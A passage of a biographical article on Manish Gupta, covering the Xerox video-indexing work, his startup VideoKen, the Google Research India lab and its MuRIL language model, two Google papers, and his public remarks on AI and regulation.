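*MMToC* (Biswas, Gandhi and Deshmukh, 2015) extended this to a full table of contents. The name stands for "multimodal method for table of content", where "multimodal" means using more than one kind of information from the video. *Easy Navigation through Instructional Videos using Automatically Generated Table of Content* (Gandhi, Biswas and colleagues) presented a demonstration version, for which three more Xerox researchers, Kundan Shrivastava, Ranjeet Kumar and Sahil Loomba, joined the group. Gupta is not an author of any of the three papers.

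Xerox turned the research into a product called TutorSpace, which Schaffhauser (2016) described in *Xerox Tech Adds Analytics to Video Capture*. Besides the table of contents, TutorSpace produced a cloud of keywords. When a student clicked on one, links appeared on the video's timeline wherever the lecturer used that term. The software also detected signs of difficulty. If a student at the tenth minute kept going back to the fifth, for example, it recommended further material on the earlier passage.

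In May 2016 Xerox licensed TutorSpace to Impartus, an Indian company that provided universities with a system for recording and distributing lectures. Its clients included Manipal University and the Great Lakes Institute of Management in Chennai. Impartus expected to add the technology to its product by that summer. In Xerox's statement, Gupta presented the deal as an example of open innovation and said better use of video could improve what students learned.

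### VideoKen

Around the end of 2016 Xerox split in two, spinning off its services business as Conduent. Gupta bought the rights to the video project and started VideoKen with Ashish Vikram, a friend from IIT Delhi who had been a vice president of engineering at Flipkart, and Vishnu Raned, who ran sales. This account of the company's origin comes from VideoKen itself, in iU eMagazine's *VideoKen is an AI-based Video Indexing and Summarization Solution*, and from an interview Gupta gave The Tech Panda in about 2017. Patent records support part of it. Yen4Ken Inc., apparently VideoKen's corporate name, owns the US patent *Method and system for generation of a table of content*, granted to Barhate, Biswas and colleagues (2019). Its six inventors include Biswas, Gandhi, Deshmukh and Loomba, but not Gupta.

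Gupta called himself an "accidental entrepreneur". He told The Tech Panda that only 20% to 25% of India's engineering graduates were considered employable. He wondered why results were so poor when so many educational videos were online, and why institutions did not teach with them. He wanted a product that offered good videos and got people to watch them. VideoKen's first product let a manager or teacher search public videos, cut clips from them and arrange them into a course. It also had notes, bookmarks and quizzes, according to IIIT Bangalore. Gupta said a German company had used it to prepare an induction course in under two weeks for graduates it hired in India.

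The software analysed a video in much the same way as the Xerox system. The 2019 patent describes the main steps:

1. The program identifies key phrases in the video with the help of outside data sources.
2. It divides the video into segments, each with its own group of key phrases.
3. It selects at least one key phrase from each segment.
4. It builds the table of contents from the selected phrases.

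A second Yen4Ken patent, *Methods and systems for segmenting multimedia content* (Biswas, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2019), covers dividing a video into segments, including a way to estimate how many segments it should have and how long each should be. Viewers could click on an entry in the table of contents to jump to that part of the video, or search a transcript. Gupta acknowledged in 2017 that the table of contents worked only for videos with slides. The phrase cloud, which picked out a video's important terms, did not have this restriction.

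Some organizations bought the course-building product, but many others did not want to replace their existing training systems. They were interested in the indexing, so VideoKen began to sell it separately, for marketing and sales videos as well as training. It connected the indexing engine to video platforms such as Zoom and Brightcove. In February 2019 it became a partner of another platform, Kaltura, according to .406 Ventures (2019). Inc42's *AI-Based Video Solutions Startup VideoKen Secures Second Round Of Seed Funding* reported that the company planned to use new investment to expand in North America.

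VideoKen said that by July 2019, a month before Gupta left, it had raised $1.93 million and had over 15,000 monthly users. It named Accenture, Bosch, Oracle and Tata Consultancy Services among its customers, and said the websites using it included those of ACM's webinars and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It also claimed that indexing typically multiplied the total time people spent watching a video by two to four, but did not explain how it had measured this. VideoKen hoped to have several hundred thousand monthly users within two or three years.

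The company continued under Raned. Microsoft's *#LaunchWithAI*, an undated article from after Gupta's departure, names Raned as chief executive. The company had replaced its own speech recognition with Microsoft's, which halved the cost of transcription, and could process about a thousand hours of video a day. More than 100 "learning leaders" used it, though the article gives no user count to compare with the 2019 forecast. Gupta kept a connection with VideoKen after he moved to Google. IIT Madras has described him as an adviser to the company, and Stackforce lists him as a board member.

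### Fellowships and academic posts

ACM elected Gupta a Fellow in 2012, while he was at Goldman Sachs, for his earlier work at IBM. ACM (2012) cited his "contributions to high performance computing software and compiler optimizations". He was one of 52 new Fellows that year. INAE elected him a Fellow in 2015, in its section for computer and information technology. He received IIT Delhi's Distinguished Alumnus Award no later than 2016, since it appears in a biography that One Globe Forum published while he was at Xerox.

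His main academic post was Infosys Foundation Chair Professor at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore (IIIT Bangalore). dblp dates this affiliation from 2017, the year he started VideoKen. He held the chair alongside his work in industry, and Analytics India Magazine's *IITians Spearheading the AI Revolution in India* still gave him the title in June 2021, while he was at Google. His current biography at Ashoka University does not mention the chair, so he has probably given it up.

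Gupta is also connected with two research centres at IIT Madras, but neither describes what he does for it, so it is hard to tell how active these connections are. The Robert Bosch Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence was founded in August 2017, and Gupta visited it on September 12, 2018. Its outdated profile of him still describes him as VideoKen's chief executive. The Centre for Responsible AI lists him as a "Member" and gives his former title of Director of Google Research India.

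Gupta's most clearly current post is at Ashoka University, whose website lists him as an adviser to the Ashoka School of Advanced Computing and gives his present title at Google DeepMind. An older Ashoka page lists him as an adviser to its Centre for Data, Learning and Decision Sciences.

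## Google Research India, Google DeepMind and his public views on AI

In September 2019 Google opened Google Research India, an AI laboratory in Bangalore, with Gupta as its head. Writing for the company in *Google Research India*, Yagnik (2019) described two aims for the laboratory. It would do basic research in computer science and AI, partly with Indian universities, and apply that research to health care, agriculture and education as well as to Google's own products. Milind Tambe, a Harvard professor, took a joint appointment as Director of AI for Social Good and was to build up the applied work in those public fields. According to ACM, by 2021 Gupta's team was also working on computer vision and on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in the same environment.

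### The move to Google DeepMind

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by combining its Brain team with DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). Gupta's teams probably joined about a year later. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that every Google Research team that built AI models would move to Google DeepMind, along with Google Research's responsible AI teams. The note does not mention India. But on July 17, Banks and Padmanabhan (2024) credited new language tools to "the Google DeepMind India team" in *The I/O journey continues in Bengaluru*, and Google (2024) used almost the same name in its post on the event. That month Gupta gave an interview to Business Standard as a Google DeepMind executive, published as Abrar's *India uniquely positioned to drive new AI innovations*.

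Stackforce gives different dates, with Gupta leaving his Google Research post in May 2024 and becoming a Senior Director at Google DeepMind in November, and lists nothing in between. He may have been promoted in November, since an undated TelecomTalk report calls him Research Director at Google DeepMind, while Businessworld, covering a talk he gave in November 2024, calls him Senior Director. His INAE profile gives the new title but still lists him as Director of Google Research India "to present", so he may have kept the older role, or the entry may be out of date.

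It is unclear when Japan became part of his job, as Google Research gives no date. His responsibilities already extended beyond India by July 2025, when the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, called him Senior Director for India and APAC (the Asia-Pacific region) in The Week's *Google to collaborate with IIT Bombay's BharatGen* (2025).

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the management of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis's announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, doesn't mention Gupta or the Indian teams, and it is not publicly known whether the change affected Gupta's position.

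### MuRIL and India's languages

The laboratory's best-documented early project was a language model. In 2021 Gupta told ACM that India had over 1,500 languages, 22 of them official, and that only about 11% of its people spoke English. Existing models worked poorly with Indian languages. Most of these languages had little online text to train on, and people mixed languages within a sentence and typed Indian words in Latin letters with no fixed spelling.

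For example, *MuRIL* (Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports that Multilingual BERT (mBERT), an earlier Google model, classified a positive Hindi sentence as negative. The sentence, written in Latin letters, was *achchha hua account band nahin hua*, or "It's good that the account hasn't closed." It borrows "account" from English, and its positive meaning depends on a negation, since *band* means "closed" and *nahin* means "not". One example cannot prove the cause, but mBERT was generally weak with such text. A language model breaks words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and mBERT's vocabulary contained few pieces from Indian languages, so it cut Indian words into many small fragments, which carry less meaning. Latin spelling makes this worse because it varies from person to person, as with *nahin* and *nahi*.

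MuRIL, short for Multilingual Representations for Indian Languages, covers 16 Indian languages and English. It has the same basic design as BERT, with 236 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its developers trained it on about 16 billion distinct tokens, or word pieces, in two ways. They hid some of the words in text in one language and trained the model to predict them. They also did this with pairs of texts, each made up of a passage and either its English translation or the same passage spelled in Latin letters. The model could use either version to fill gaps in the other, and so learned to connect them.

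The amount of text varied greatly between languages. To stop the largest from dominating, the developers repeated each language's Wikipedia text according to a multiplier:

multiplier = (tokens in the largest language / tokens in this language)^0.7

A language with a thousandth as much text as the largest one gets a multiplier of about 126, which brings its total to roughly an eighth of the largest language's. Repetition gives a small language more weight in training but adds no new sentences.

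Khanuja and colleagues then tested MuRIL and mBERT on Indian languages. For every task except matching translations, they first trained both models further on English examples. They also converted four of the test sets into Latin letters. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | mBERT, native script | MuRIL, native script | mBERT, Latin letters | MuRIL, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 58.0 | 77.6 | 14.2 | 57.7 |
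| Labelling parts of speech | 71.2 | 75.0 | 28.2 | 62.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 66.8 | 74.1 | 39.2 | 64.7 |
| Matching sentences with their translations | 18.4 | 25.2 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| Average of these four | 53.6 | 63.0 | 21.1 | 48.9 |

With three question-answering tests included, the native-script averages were 59.1 for mBERT and 68.6 for MuRIL. MuRIL's advantage was larger on text spelled in Latin letters, where mBERT's scores fell by 32 points and MuRIL's by 14. In the third task, which has three possible answers, mBERT did only slightly better than guessing.

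Some of that advantage may come from how the developers built the test. They converted the test sets to Latin letters with the same software that had produced much of MuRIL's Latin-letter training text, and software spells more consistently than people do. *IndicXNLI* (2022), a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another, supports the native-script results. It found MuRIL the best of the models it compared across Indian languages, though XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, sometimes beat it when the test was in English.

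Gupta said that Partha Talukdar and Aravindan Raghuveer led the teams doing this language work. Talukdar is the last of the paper's 14 authors, who include a colleague named Shruti Gupta but not Manish Gupta.

MuRIL analyses text, but Google's language work in India has since moved to models that can also hold conversations and write long answers. These are Gemini, its main model family, and Gemma, a family that other developers can download and adapt. In July 2025 Gupta said that three Indian companies, Sarvam, Soket AI and Gnani, were building models on Gemma for the government's India AI Mission. Sarvam had already used Gemma to build a system that translates long texts. The Indian team's own releases had also changed, and in 2024 they included IndicGenBench, which tests how well models generate text in Indian languages, and CALM, a way of combining a specialized language model with Gemma.

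Data was still scarce, especially for speech. Google and the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) were recording people across the country in Project Vaani. By November 2024, according to Businessworld, they had collected 14,500 hours of speech from 80 districts, in 59 languages, 15 of which had previously had no digital data. Gupta said the project would make its recordings freely available.

### Two papers from the Google years

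Google Research lists two papers under Gupta's authored publications. The first, *Walking with PACE* (Nathani, Motwani and colleagues, 2022), is about automated fitness coaching. Gupta's part in it is unclear, because *SmartWalkCoach* (2026), a later paper on a walking assistant, cites it in full with 14 authors, including Talukdar and Raghuveer but not Gupta.

PACE uses fixed rules, based on the psychologist B. J. Fogg's model of behaviour, to judge a user's state and suggest an encouraging text message. In a 21-day trial of coaching by chat, researchers randomly assigned 18 people to an ordinary human coach and 15 to a coach who operated PACE. The PACE group was active on 85.33% of days, compared with 92% for the other group, and averaged 6,674 steps, compared with 6,605. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Nathani and colleagues concluded that PACE "strongly emulated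 human coaching".

That conclusion is too strong for so small a trial. Over three weeks, the percentages amount to about 3.1 inactive days per person with PACE and 1.7 with a human coach. "Not significant" means only that chance could plausibly produce a gap of this size. The abstract does not say how much individuals varied, but an invented figure shows the problem. If the standard deviation within each group was 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

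15 × √(1/18 + 1/15) ≈ 5.2 points

The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 17 points in favour of the human coaches to 4 points in favour of PACE. That range includes no difference, but also a loss of more than three active days in three weeks with PACE. On the same assumption, a trial would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6.67 points. To show that the two methods were equally good, the researchers would have had to set beforehand the largest difference that was too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval fell within that limit in both directions.

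The trial also did not test PACE working alone, because a person handled the conversations. It had no uncoached group, so it could not show that either kind of coaching made people walk more. The researchers later trained a program on the human coaches' chat logs to predict a coach's next action. The program scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gupta is a named author of the second paper, *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021), which is about detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. Its motivation is that image-recognition networks often give confident but wrong answers about unfamiliar images. One remedy is to have a second model flag such images first. The paper uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images and can estimate how likely a given image is, based on what it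 has learned. An unfamiliar image should get a low likelihood.

In practice it often gets a high one. A VAE trained on small greyscale pictures of clothes rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothes. The reason was brightness. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the formula gives black or white pixels a better score than grey ones, and the images of digits are mostly black. The authors therefore subtract the score that the same image would get if the VAE reconstructed it perfectly:

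corrected score = log-likelihood of the image − log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction

The remainder depends much less on how dark the image is. For versions of the VAE with no exact formula, or where the bias appears only in practice, they estimate the correction from the training images. Contrast causes a second bias, which they reduce by rescaling every image so that its darkest 5% of pixels become black and its brightest 5% white.

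After correction, the VAE trained on clothes separated them from digits perfectly. Further tests used nine sets of images. A model was trained on each in turn, with the other sets and random noise as outliers, and the correction improved detection in nearly every case. The method was also 50 to 100 times faster than a rival that retrains part of the model for every image. But most outliers were of a completely different kind from the training images, such as traffic signs shown to a model trained on faces. A deployed system may also encounter subtler changes, such as a familiar object photographed with a different camera, and these tests give little evidence of how the method would handle them.

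### Public statements on AI

The paper came out in August 2021, and the next month Gupta raised the same problem in his interview with ACM. He said that researchers still had a limited understanding of why deep learning worked, and that its methods "continue to fail in spectacular ways". His examples were wrong predictions made with confidence, and unfairness.

He was more hopeful about preventive health care, the area he said excited him personally. Phones and wearable devices could help people live more healthily and warn those at high risk of a disease to see a doctor, which he thought would improve health and lower costs. He also listed technical obstacles, including privacy, fairness and class imbalance, which arises because most people do not have any given disease. If one person in a thousand has it, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99.9% accurate but misses every case.

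By November 2024 he was urging India to invest more in AI research. At a Google event for startups in Bengaluru, he said that everyone should be able to get information in their native language, and gave a farmer's daughter as an example. He also praised Niramai, an Indian company that screens for breast cancer with thermal images, and said that its method could find tumours "well before mammography can". Businessworld's report of the talk cites no study for this claim. He ended by asking the audience to build and deploy AI responsibly.

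In April 2025 he acknowledged that models still gave different answers to the same question in English and in a regional language. He said that someone who learned mathematics in Tamil can answer a problem posed in another language, but that such transfer is hard for AI systems. Bizz Buzz's *Man + Machine* (2025) reports that he claimed "pretty significant progress" for Gemini and invited the government to open its archives for training. Asked whether AI-generated text and images would contaminate future training data, he pointed to SynthID, Google DeepMind's system for marking AI output with a hidden signature. SynthID can help only with material from generators that use it.

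Gupta's later remarks emphasized science more. In July 2025 he said that 150,000 researchers in India were using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. His remark that year that a PhD's work now takes seconds was most likely about AlphaFold too. A doctoral student could spend years finding the structure of a single protein by experiment, while AlphaFold can often predict one very quickly. But this is only one step in the research. Scientists still have to choose the protein, check the prediction where it matters and find out what the protein does. Developing a drug takes longer still, because they must also find a molecule that acts on the protein and test it for safety and effect. Varun Mayya asked Hassabis about this gap between the tool and a usable drug while moderating a public conversation with him in Bengaluru, according to IISc's *Fireside Chat*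 (2026).

On December 16, 2025, Gupta called AI humanity's most powerful force for progress, in a PTI report published by The Week as *AI most powerful force for progress boosts scientific discovery capabilities* (2025). Six days later, in another PTI report, published by Rediff Money as *AI Impact* (2025), he compared AI to fire and electricity and said its long-term impact was "still underestimated". He expected it to help find cures for diseases that had resisted treatment and to raise human abilities to levels that are hard to imagine.

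In his clearest remarks on regulation, in the same report, Gupta said that AI was too important to leave unregulated but that the rules should be balanced, and he commended the Indian government for not getting in the way of innovation. He had made a similar point in April, according to *Inside Google DeepMind's Mission Beyond DeepSeek* (Asoodani, 2025). Google has an interest in how India regulates AI, having announced a $15 billion investment in Indian AI infrastructure that October. On safety, he said that his company applied responsible AI principles from the choice of data to deployment to avoid harm.

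These are general positions, and in the report he doesn't name a rule he would support or oppose. Hassabis has been much more specific. In July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A search of Gupta's published interviews and reported talks found no statement on that proposal or on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though those sources cover only part of his public remarks.
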